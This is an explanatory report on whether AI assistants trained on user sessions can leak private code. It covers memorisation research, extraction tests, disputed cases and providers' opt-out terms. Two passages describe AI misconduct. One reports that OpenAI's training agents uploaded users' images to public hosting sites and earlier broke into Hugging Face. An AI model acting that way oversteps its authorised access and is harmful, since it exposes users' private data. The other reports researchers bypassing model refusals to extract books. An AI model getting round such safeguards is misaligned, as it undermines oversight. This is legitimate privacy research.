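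A coding agent's outputs can restate private code in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also found more memorisation when the training data repeated earlier parts of a conversation at each turn, as happens when a provider turns every request in an agent's session into a separate training example. They suggest training on whole dialogues instead.

### Ideas without the text

The methods so far match words, numbers or tokens, so they would miss a rewritten version of Mara's function. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for rewritten functions by running the code.

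The researchers took public functions from the training data of four open models and used another model to pick out those with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as hard-coded business rules. Each model had to complete a function from its opening line and up to 250 tokens of preceding code. A coding agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten different inputs and compared the results. They counted a function as memorised if the two versions agreed at least 80% of the time, their code differed substantially in wording, and an earlier version of the model that had not been trained on the target data failed the test.

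Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. In one case, the model reproduced the original's hard-coded logic in mostly different wording, while the earlier version of the model produced different logic. The models reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of functions nearly word for word. Text matching missed over 90% of the functions that the agent flagged, so a provider that checks only for copied text could overlook most of the leaked logic. Memorisation of this kind was more common for functions with many similar variants in the training data, so it would tend to affect standard techniques more than one person's invention.

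This is good evidence that Mara's constant could reach Jonas inside a function with new names and a new structure. It is weaker evidence that her idea could reach him, because the models had the original function's opening line. The most relevant experiments for the advice to correct for depth before smoothing are about facts.

Wei and colleagues trained some of their Hubble models on reworded versions of invented biographies. These models could answer new questions about the people described, so they had learned the facts, not just the wording. Including a test question in the training data only once was also enough to raise a model's score on three sets of questions. But the models often could not apply what they had learned when the wording or format changed. After training on reworded exam questions, they could not answer the originals. On another test, training on a question in one format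 made them worse at answering it in a different one.

For Mara's idea to leak, a model would have to make a similar jump, from a comment in her code to advice in a chat about drifting readings. These experiments suggest that this is possible, but they don't show that it happens with one person's unpublished method. Testing it directly would be hard, because a capable model might suggest correcting before smoothing without having seen her file. Researchers would need to compare it with a second model trained the same way but without her session.

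### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any one person's data can change the model, whether the change shows up as copied text, rewritten logic or an idea. Take two training sets that are identical except that one includes a particular record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair D and D′ and every set of possible results S,

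P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose a model trained without Mara's record would answer a certain prompt with her function one time in a million. Training with the record can raise this to at most 2.72 in a million, plus δ. The same limit means that, leaving δ aside, someone who thinks it 50% likely that her record was in the training set could not become more than about 73% sure by studying the model.

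At each training step, the usual method limits how much any single example can change the weights, then adds random noise to the combined update. The noise hides the effect of one example but leaves patterns that many examples share.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one training example and Mara's function appears in ten, the factor for all ten together is e^10, or about 22,000. A probability of one in a million could then rise to about 2%, before allowing for δ, which also grows. A user-level guarantee avoids this by comparing training sets with and without everything Mara contributed. It still weakens if her colleagues open the same file, because the function then appears in several users' data. For three users, the factor is about 20.

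In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned six open coding models with differential privacy, setting ε at 0.1, 1 and 10. They report much less memorisation for every type of snippet. The models became slightly worse at predicting code but wrote working programs as well as before, and sometimes better. But Du and colleagues warn that training language models in general with strong privacy guarantees can make them less useful.

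Catal and colleagues' formal privacy guarantee applies to individual snippets rather than to developers. They also set δ at one divided by the number of training samples, which is too large for the guarantee to mean much. A procedure that published one randomly chosen sample in full would meet that limit even with ε = 0. Their direct measurements of memorisation are therefore more informative than the guarantee.

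Google has used differential privacy with user-level guarantees to train the small models that predict the next word in its Gboard phone keyboard. For VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model it released in 2025, the guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each user. The cleaning steps that providers describe for interaction data offer no comparable guarantee.

### From the laboratory to a commercial model

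Leaks are probably less likely in practice than in these experiments. The researchers usually supplied the true prefix and often trained for several passes on small datasets, such as the 25 code repositories that Catal and colleagues used. Even the largest Hubble training set, at 500 billion tokens, is a thirtieth of the 15 trillion used to train Meta's Llama 3, and dilution should be stronger at Llama 3's scale.

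Larger models generally memorise from fewer copies, though in the StarCoder2 experiment the smallest model was the most affected by heavily repeated fine-tuning data. Most of the experiments use one greedy attempt and look for nearly exact text, so they miss passages that appear only occasionally and functions the model has rewritten. Few follow a passage through the further rounds of training that a commercial model goes through before release.

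Another reason for doubt is that none of these studies trained models on recorded sessions from real users. Pappu and colleagues used programs written by a model, while Salerno, Meeus, Catal and their respective colleagues used public repositories. Catal and colleagues found that models most readily memorised snippets that were frequent and predictable. The value 0.73194 is neither frequent nor predictable, although an agent's session might make it frequent by repeating it.

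Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy in AI and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for users' conversations. Yet *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, found little work on how memorisation carries through reinforcement learning, the training stage in which Cursor uses its customers' reactions.

An outsider cannot fill these gaps by choosing the most realistic experiment, because GitHub has not published the training method or the number of copies for its customers' sessions, and the rates vary by a large factor with both.

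## Extraction tests on models already in use

Tests on commercial products include the effects of later rounds of training and any output filters, which most laboratory experiments leave out. But the testers seldom know what the provider trained on, so they usually look for text that was almost certainly in the training data, such as public code or famous books.

### GitHub's count of copied code

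In 2021, while Copilot was in technical preview, GitHub measured how often it copied code in everyday work. Nearly 300 employees had used it in an internal trial, and the study covered all 453,780 Python suggestions they received up to 7 May.

Software first searched the suggestions for stretches of at least 60 "words" that also appeared, in the same order, in Copilot's training data. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, and an average line of code has about ten words, so the threshold was roughly six lines. If a match extended back into code the developer had already typed, that code counted toward the 60 words. The search found 473 suggestions that met the threshold.

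A GitHub engineer then sorted the 473 cases by hand. Of these, 288 were near-repeats of other cases, and 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or code that almost anybody would write the same way. That left 41 recitations, or about one in 11,000 suggestions. A developer using Copilot for Python would have seen one roughly every ten weeks (95% confidence interval: 7 to 13 weeks).

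All 41 recitations came from widely repeated public code. Copilot trained on public files and processed each one once, so it encountered a passage many times only if many files contained it. Each recitation appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. The most common, the text of the GNU General Public License, appeared over 700,000 times. Copilot mostly recited near the start of a file, where it had little of the developer's own code as context.

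The search could have found a long passage from a single file, but it found none. It was much less suited to short code. Mara's whole function has 21 to 31 "words", depending on how one counts underscores and decimal points, so the software would normally have discarded even a perfect copy.

### Whole books from production models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 published books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, typically a sentence or two, and if it continued correctly, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team had to bypass their safeguards.

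A passage counted only if it was nearly word for word and at least 100 words long. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
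| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright novels. Most runs on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. All four models are more than a year old, and current ones may behave differently.

As a control, the team included a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in the training data. None of the models could continue it, which suggests that they reproduced the other books from their training data rather than guessing well. All the models also failed to continue *The Duchess War*, so being in the training data was apparently not enough to make a book extractable. This 2012 romance was probably in their training data, because it is in a collection of pirated books that developers have often used.

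Ahmed and colleagues chose most of the books because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised them heavily. Their results therefore show how much a commercial model can reproduce in favourable cases, and are weak evidence of how much it would reproduce from an average book.

A failed attempt also does not show that the model has memorised nothing. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the team recovered more text by starting afresh at each chapter. With *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 produced no passage that counted as extracted, though its version included the book's characters and parts of its plot. Jonas might likewise get Mara's method without her wording, which would score zero on this test.

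### Credentials in code suggestions

Credentials are closer to Mara's constant, because leaking even a short string is enough to do harm. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding exposed credentials, describes a test from about 2023 by researchers in Hong Kong. They collected public GitHub files that contained passwords or access keys, removed the credential from each, and asked Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer to fill in what was missing.

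Copilot made 8,127 suggestions in response to 900 prompts, and 2,702 of them contained a plausible credential, meaning one that had the right format, looked random and was not an obvious placeholder. CodeWhisperer produced 129 plausible credentials in 736 suggestions. Many of these credentials may have been invented, but the researchers found at least 200 of Copilot's 2,702 in code on GitHub.

Some were the same credentials that the researchers had removed. Others came from different repositories, so a prompt built from one developer's file had produced another developer's key. Something similar would have to happen for Jonas to receive Mara's constant, though these keys, unlike her constant, had been public. The prompts also came from real files with a gap exactly where a key belonged, which is a much stronger cue than Jonas would give.

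The researchers could not explain the other 2,500 or so. The assistant might have made them up or learned them from a source GitHub's search does not cover. For ethical reasons, the researchers tried only a subset, such as keys meant for testing.

### How often chatbots copy in ordinary use

Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in New York over the use of their work in training. Experts for both sides have searched millions of chat logs, which has produced figures for ordinary conversations.

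Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, describes a search by the plaintiff authors' expert. In 8.2 million conversations with Copilot, he found 24 responses that shared 30 words with one of the 212 books in the case. This Copilot is Microsoft's general chatbot, not GitHub's coding assistant. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) also reports 24 cases, involving news articles, in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The publishers' experts found even lower rates.

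The figures for news in Microsoft's chatbot are far higher. According to *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an expert for the publishers found 59,545 conversations that shared at least 16 words with news text used to "ground" the chatbot. The chatbot had retrieved this text in order to answer, so the matches are not evidence of memorisation.

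| Product | What the search counted | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, 2021 | Recitations of at least 60 code "words" from the training data | 41 in 453,780 suggestions | 0.009% |
| Microsoft's Copilot chatbot | At least 30 words from any of 212 books | 24 in 8.2 million conversations | 0.0003% |
| ChatGPT | Word-for-word passages from the publishers' articles | 24 in 20 million conversations | 0.0001% |
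| Microsoft's Copilot chatbot | At least 16 words from news text used for grounding | 59,545 in 8.2 million conversations | 0.7% |

Although the thresholds differ, the gap between the last row and the two above it is so large that copying from retrieved text is probably much more common than copying from memory. If Mara's function did appear on Jonas's screen, retrieval would be the first explanation to check.

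The low rates in the middle rows count only copying from the works named in the lawsuits, because those were the only works the experts in New York looked for. GitHub, by contrast, compared Copilot's suggestions with everything Copilot had trained on. Abu-Fadel reports that all 8.2 million conversations mentioned the publishers' websites, and that Microsoft says this made matches more likely. That is a fair point about news, but a conversation that mentions a newspaper is not obviously more likely to contain a passage from a novel.

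A low rate can also mean many cases. At the rate Microsoft gives for books, a billion conversations would produce about 2,900 copied passages.

Experts found more copied text when they tried to make the models produce it. The authors' expert made about 5.3 million attempts, using real passages hundreds of words long as prompts, and Microsoft says that fewer than 1% produced a 30-word match. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) reports that the attempts produced 437 passages from 43 of the 212 books, while the chat logs contained matches for only ten books.

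Microsoft concludes that memorisation is "more a hypothetical technical curiosity than a practical reality". It also calls "memorization" a misnomer, arguing that researchers see only the outputs. But Lemley and Cooper describe extraction as an observable consequence of memorisation, whatever legal status courts give the memorised text.

OpenAI also cites a test in which its expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in over 68,000 outputs. But at the rate of copying found in the ChatGPT logs, 68,000 outputs would contain an average of 0.08 cases. The expert would almost certainly have found none even at that rate, so the test cannot distinguish it from zero.

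These figures don't measure the chance of a leak from Mara's session. Her function is 16 words long when split at spaces, so a search for 30-word matches would miss it. Most of the conversations were also unrelated to the books in the case. It would be more useful for her to know how often a model produces her code when somebody asks for help with a similar problem.

### What the public-code filter can recognise

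At the end of its 2021 study, GitHub said it planned to build the same kind of search into Copilot, to show developers when a suggestion matched the training data and where the code came from. Copilot's current filter, which uses a 150-character comparison, searches public repositories rather than the training data.

In 2021 the training data was public code, so it made little difference whether the filter searched the training data or an index of public code. Once private sessions enter training, a model can memorise code that the public index does not contain, and a filter that searches only that index will miss it.

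The filter cannot recognise Mara's function, and the same seems to be true of private code in general. GitHub also could not treat the lack of a match as a warning, because more than 99% of suggestions in the 2021 study had no significant match, and most of those were presumably new code.

The filter could catch code from Mara's file in two cases, but neither would help her much. If the file included a long passage from an open-source project, the filter could catch that passage, though not the part she wrote. It could also catch her own code after somebody published it. If Jonas accepted the function and put his project on GitHub, the index might then include it, and the filter would trace Mara's function to Jonas.

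Even then, the filter might miss the function in a third developer's file. The function is only about 115 characters long, so a 150-character comparison would include some of that developer's own code, which would not match.

The weakness of GitHub's filter is in what it searches, and other kinds of filter can recognise private material. Software can block strings that look like access keys without knowing whose they are, and GitGuardian recommends checking outputs this way. A provider could also compare each suggestion with the sessions it trained on, but it would have to keep a searchable copy of its customers' private code, and it could not tell Jonas the source of a match without revealing something about Mara.

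Filters can also fail on material they are meant to catch. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more than three-quarters of *Harry Potter* from Gemini, even though Google's safeguards against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some of their tests.

### Why outsiders cannot easily test for private sessions

A tester needs the original to recognise a copy. GitHub had Copilot's training data, Ahmed and colleagues had digital copies of the books, and the experts in New York had the works named in the lawsuits. The Hong Kong researchers could search GitHub but could not trace the credentials they didn't find there.

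A researcher looking for leaks from private sessions doesn't have the text of those sessions to compare with a model's output. Suppose she asks an assistant for echo-sounder code and gets a function containing 0.73194. She has no reason to notice that number among thousands of other constants. Even if she did, it could have come from Mara's session, an old manual or a deleted public repository, or the model could have generated it without copying it from anywhere.

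Ahmed and colleagues also did not know what the four companies had trained on, but they could infer that a book was in the training data because a model is extremely unlikely to match 100 words of a known text by chance. That argument doesn't work if nobody outside the provider has seen the text. Even for a known text, it would be weak if the match were a function of 16 words.

Mara has her original code, so she could test whether a model reproduces it. She could ask a new model for the function, then ask a model that finished training before her session as a control, like the novel from July 2025. But if she types the function's opening lines into an assistant, she sends part of it to the provider again. A failed attempt would not prove much, since the team extracted more of *Harry Potter* from GPT-4.1 after changing its approach. She could also test only for her own work, so her results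 would not give an overall rate of leakage.

The provider can run these tests far more easily because it has both the sessions and the model's outputs. GitHub's 2021 method would work on customers' sessions if the company lowered the threshold for short functions and kept the sessions long enough to make the comparison.

### From famous books to a single session

These results can be read as showing that the danger is real. Commercial models have reproduced other people's credentials and long passages from books, despite safeguards. Claude reproduced whole books once the team had bypassed its refusals, while Gemini and Grok complied with the first request and then reproduced most of *Harry Potter*. This is good evidence about the last steps of the chain. If a model has memorised Mara's function, she cannot count on refusals or filters to keep it from Jonas.

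There is also fairly strong evidence for the opposing view, that results from much-repeated texts are weak evidence about a session that appeared only once in the training data. Every recitation in GitHub's study came from code in at least ten files, and the books that the models recited best are among the most widely copied in the world. A private function used once in a very large training set is much more like *The Duchess War*, which none of the four models could continue, even though that novel, unlike the function, had been public for years.

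These views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what happens after a model has memorised something and the other is about whether it memorises it. Mara's function may well appear more than once in the training data, because agents resend their history. If the provider kept several copies and fine-tuned on a small set of sessions, her function would no longer be comparable to rarely repeated public text. None of the tests on commercial models covers that case.

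## Reported cases of unpublished work resurfacing

People who suspect that a model has leaked their work can compare its output with the original, but they don't know whether their sessions were used for training, or for which models. A close resemblance is therefore not enough to show that training was the cause. It also matters whether the work was private, who else knew about it, whether the provider trained the model after receiving the work, and whether the user had opted out.

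### The enzymes Mestre's team called "jumbotrons"

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that makes DNA from an RNA template. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, a layout that resembles part of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the find to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

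About 950 Claude agents worked on the search for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on his interview with The New York Times, reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 in viruses called jumbo phages, and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons".

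Claude had received much of this work. The team used it to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the enzymes in a private Claude account. He told Anadolu Agency, in an interview printed in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), that extensions also let Claude access parts of his research environment, including Slack messages and the Google Drive that held his projects.

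He describes an overlap in the discovery itself, not in wording or code. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, and he told Anadolu Agency that both groups had found the same genes in the same viruses. If his sessions did contribute, an idea must have passed through training and come out as a research result, which goes well beyond anything the controlled experiments have demonstrated.

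Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, reports that Mestre says he described the system in 2022. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that his team knew of the repeats "more than one year ago". Anthropic concedes that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and claims only that Claude was apparently the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein. Priority therefore depends on when Mestre's team noticed the repeats, which outsiders cannot check until the team publishes.

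Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction shaped the search far more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. He told Anadolu Agency that Claude received a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already prepared.

This explanation has good support. According to Anthropic's technical report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the search ran "without human intervention", but in the later phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to a scientist quoted by Recul. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems." If specialists did already know about them, they could have steered the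 search towards promising areas without anyone reading Mestre's sessions or training on them.

Coincidence is also more plausible than the odds of a random pick suggest. A system picked at random from the 3,500 candidates would have had only a 0.6% chance of being among the 20 that the agents wrote up. But the agents were looking for striking examples, as Mestre's team presumably was, and a long row of regular repeats stands out to anyone who looks at the DNA. One agent wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". This suggests it found the pattern in the data it was given, though a model that training had nudged towards these enzymes would also have seen the repeats and might have written the same thing.

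### What Anthropic's denial covers

Anthropic said in a statement to The New York Times that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system" (ART is its name for the find). This does not contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished.

The company said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". Taken literally, this would rule out training as the cause whether or not Mestre had opted out. But it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms, which permit training on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it. Both can be true, since Anthropic may not have used that permission, but it asked consumers for it in 2025, and it would be surprising if no Claude model had been trained on such data a year later.

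The statement may cover only the models that ran the enzyme search and not later ones, but Mestre told The New York Times that he was concerned about the training of "future versions". "Transcripts" is also narrower than "data", and might not include ratings or examples that Anthropic had derived from conversations. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports the denial in Turkish as covering users' input, which sounds broader, but the English wording is the better guide because the Turkish is a translation.

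Anthropic also said that its molecular biology team has no access to user transcripts. If this is right, the scientists who set up the search could not have read Mestre's drafts. The assurance matters more than it would for an ordinary laboratory, because Anthropic describes "a single team" that does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. It does not cover employees elsewhere in the company who assemble general training data.

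Anthropic's exclusion for connectors would have covered only part of Mestre's material, because he also discussed unpublished work with Claude directly.

A simple check would be for Anthropic to search the training data of the models involved for the nickname "Jumbotron" near the words "reverse transcriptase". Few documents can use the two together, since "Jumbotron" ordinarily means a stadium screen. A match would show that Mestre's work had reached the training set, though it would not prove that the model had used the passage. Finding no match would be fairly reassuring if an independent auditor ran the search. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, Mestre is giving up Claude despite the denial.

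### Two mathematicians and their Codex sessions

A dispute earlier the same month involved a coding assistant more directly. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had used Claude and Codex extensively.

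Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that he and his collaborator had put "all our drafts for the whole of this project" into Codex sessions. After hearing that OpenAI had a team on a related problem with a similar approach, Buckmaster asked whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data, which addresses retrieval but not training. Buckmaster says he asked again about training and got no answer.

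In its first public account, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not accessed the pair's private data, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). De-identification may itself be why OpenAI could not rule this out, since it makes training examples harder to trace back to a user.

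OpenAI later gave a firmer answer. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of an article in Science, reports that the company's investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. The word "recent" leaves a gap. The chronology is as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
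| Most of the preceding year | Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex |
| 15 August | They make their breakthrough |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two of the prize problems have fallen, and starts its own attempt |
| 5 September | Its agents reach a solution after about 88 hours |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces the result |

The breakthrough itself could have reached the model through training only if OpenAI collected the session, selected it and trained on it within 17 days. If the model's training data ended before 15 August, the dates alone would let OpenAI rule this out. But the pair's earlier drafts had months to enter a training set, and a statement about recent activity might not cover them. It is harder to judge how useful those drafts would have been, since they could contain most of the method or mostly dead ends.

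The rumours are a simpler explanation for the timing, and the one OpenAI gives. A rival who hears that a famous problem has been solved learns that an attempt is worth paying for, even if the rumour contains no mathematics. Buckmaster says it was eventually agreed that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. The parties therefore seem to agree that people passed on news of the work, but they disagree about whether anything else reached OpenAI. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any ties to other research, while *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that his work with Codex influenced the company's direction.

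Research POP notes that neither Buckmaster nor Mestre claims to have proof. Science also raised the possibility that a provider could analyse conversations in bulk to learn which problems are attracting attention and where researchers seem close to a result, even if no model memorised their work. De-identification offers little protection in a small field, because a handful of people asking about the same unusual problem stand out even without their names. A promise not to train on conversations would not necessarily forbid this kind of analysis. There is no evidence that it happened in either dispute.

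### A character's name in a private document

In August 2026, a solo game developer reported that Google's Gemini had leaked the name of an unreleased character in *Operation Octo*, an underwater strategy game by Klub Kofta Studio. A player had been getting surprisingly obscure answers about the game from Gemini. When the developer suggested asking about future content, the reply included the name "Vantage Tripod". According to GamesRadar+'s *Google AI leaks "scarily accurate and very specific" game detail*, the developer had never told anyone the name and believed that it existed in digital form only in a private Google Doc.

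An exact name is stronger evidence than a similar idea, but fans already knew half of this one. The developer had drawn the creature while playing an online party game, and fans on the game's Discord server had worked out that a "Tripod Fish" was coming. Gemini also repeated other details from those discussions, so it evidently had access to what the fans knew. That leaves only "Vantage", which is a reasonable guess for a tripod fish in a strategy game because real ones perch above the seabed on long, stiff fins.

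The player had used a private browsing window, so Gemini probably did not take the name from the player's account or earlier chats. The name could still have come from the files of a test version of the game, or from the document itself if the developer had once shared it by link and forgotten. The developer's post attributes the answer to "Google Search AI", and an assistant connected to a search engine can consult web pages as it replies.

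TechRadar's *Is Google Gemini trained on Google docs?* reports that the outlet could not recreate the answer. This is only weak evidence against the developer's account, because a model's answers vary from run to run and search results change. Training is still one of the less likely explanations. It would require Google to have trained on a private document, and the model to have memorised a name that appeared in perhaps one file and then produced it in reply to a general question about the game.

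### Amazon's warning and the cached repositories

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had told staff not to give the chatbot confidential information, including code they were working on. She warned that OpenAI might use their inputs to train later versions, and said she had already seen output that closely matched existing material.

The timing makes it doubtful that the Amazon incident was an early leak, though people have often cited it as one. ChatGPT had been public for less than two months when the company's lawyer warned staff about it, and its underlying model had finished its main training in early 2022. Anything Amazon's staff typed could have reached the model only through one of the smaller updates made since launch. In her warning, the lawyer identified neither the output nor the material it resembled, so an outsider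 cannot tell whether the match was distinctive internal code or something any large software company might have written. The model could also have learned from the large amount of code and documentation that Amazon publishes. The lawyer's advice was still sensible, because it was mainly about what later models might learn.

Private code can resurface through a search engine's saved copy in a way that looks like a leak from training. In 2025, Lasso, an Israeli security company, found that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot could return content from one of Lasso's private GitHub repositories. The repository had briefly been public by mistake, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved a copy that Copilot could still read after Lasso made the repository private. Lasso then found more than 20,000 other repositories in the same position, belonging to more than 16,000 organisations.

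A developer who had forgotten that the work had been public for a few hours could easily mistake this for a model reproducing its training data. A training opt-out would have made no difference. Microsoft removed links to cached pages from Bing's ordinary search results in December 2024, but Lasso found that Copilot could still access the cached copies.

Anyone who suspects a leak should find out early whether the repository was ever public, even briefly, and whether any search engine or archive kept a copy. They can do much of this without the provider's help.

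### The 53 images OpenAI's agents posted

The only leak of private material from training data that a provider has confirmed involved images. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reports that the links were not publicly listed and that OpenAI had worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images. The company said this was "not an appropriate use of this data."

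The images came from users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The company had removed account details and run the material through its Privacy Filter, and it says it cannot link the images back to the users. The agents had the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in part of its training, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them.

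The agents probably received the images as attachments to their reinforcement learning tasks. An agent that needed a web address for a picture, perhaps to pass it to another online service, could get one by uploading the file to a hosting site. OpenAI says the leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to an earlier incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

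This leak came from the development process, not from regurgitation. The agents had the image files, so a model whose weights had never been updated on any of them could still have uploaded all 53. Tests for memorisation would not have predicted the leak, and differential privacy would not have prevented it, since it does not restrict what an agent does with a file during training.

The same could happen to code. If Mara allowed OpenAI to train on her full Codex environment and her project became a training task, an agent attempting the task could copy her folder to a public site. Jonas might then find the whole file through a search engine, with her name removed but the comment about smoothing still there.

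Opting out would have helped here, because the images all came from accounts that permitted training. A developer who thinks memorisation is too rare to worry about therefore still has a reason to opt out. OpenAI also excludes business, enterprise and API accounts from training unless an administrator opts in. The number of images is small for a service of ChatGPT's size, but OpenAI had kept finding new incidents and expects its review of the agents' activity to take months.

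### How far the cases go

None of these cases confirms that one user's code reached another through training. They differ in how much of the path from one user's session to another user the public evidence covers, and in what further evidence would be needed to establish the rest.

| Case | Firmest public evidence | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Mestre's enzymes | Claude received the unpublished work | The training data of the models that ran the search |
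| Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts | Codex received the drafts | The date when the model's training data ended, and a search of that data for earlier drafts |
| "Vantage Tripod" | Gemini produced the exact name | A log of the sources Gemini consulted for that answer |
| Amazon's warning | A lawyer saw a resemblance | The output and the internal material, side by side |
| OpenAI's images | User files were in the training process and agents posted them online | Nothing further, as OpenAI has confirmed the cause |

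The company under suspicion holds most of the deciding evidence. Its denial carries some weight, because its staff can check records that nobody else can see, and a false statement could seriously harm the company if exposed. But a company with a discovery to announce also has an obvious reason to word its denial carefully.

Chance will also produce striking stories, even if no model ever leaks anything. Suppose a chatbot guesses somebody's private work with uncanny accuracy once in ten million conversations. That would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations. The people who noticed would have good reason to post screenshots, while the millions of wrong guesses would go unreported.

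The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that leaks don't happen. Mestre and Buckmaster became suspicious because two of the world's most prominent AI companies announced results in the narrow fields where Mestre and Buckmaster work. Most leaks of code would be far less visible, because the developer would never see the code on another user's screen.

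## Opt-out terms compared across providers

Developers are unlikely to notice a leak, so they mostly have to rely on keeping their sessions out of training. GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Google Antigravity, Cursor, JetBrains' editors and Grok Build all have a setting meant to do this. Anthropic and GitHub recently began training on ordinary users' sessions by default, and both applied the change to existing customers.

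### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Before August 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumer chats, as Loizos reported in *Anthropic users face a new choice* (2025). Wheeler instead writes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) that Anthropic trained only on data from users who had opted in.

On 28 August, Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if the user allowed it. The change covered Claude Code when used with one of those accounts, but not Anthropic's business, government or education products, or its API.

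Existing users got a pop-up asking them to accept the new terms and choose a training setting. Loizos gave the deadline as 28 September, but Anthropic moved it to 8 October, after which nobody could keep using Claude without choosing. Wheeler classes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new privacy policy allows training unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic describes it as giving users a choice. Both descriptions have some merit, since users eventually had to respond, but anyone who accepted the terms in a hurry without changing the setting had agreed to training.

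According to Anthropic's *Data policies* (2025), the new rule applies only to new or resumed sessions, so older chats with no further activity stay out of training. If Mara discussed her function with Claude in the spring of 2025 and reopened that chat in November with training allowed, her old messages probably became eligible too, since Anthropic may use the entire conversation.

Anthropic also lengthened retention from 30 days to five years for people who allow training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes the five years as a maximum, during which the company may keep de-identified data in its training pipelines.

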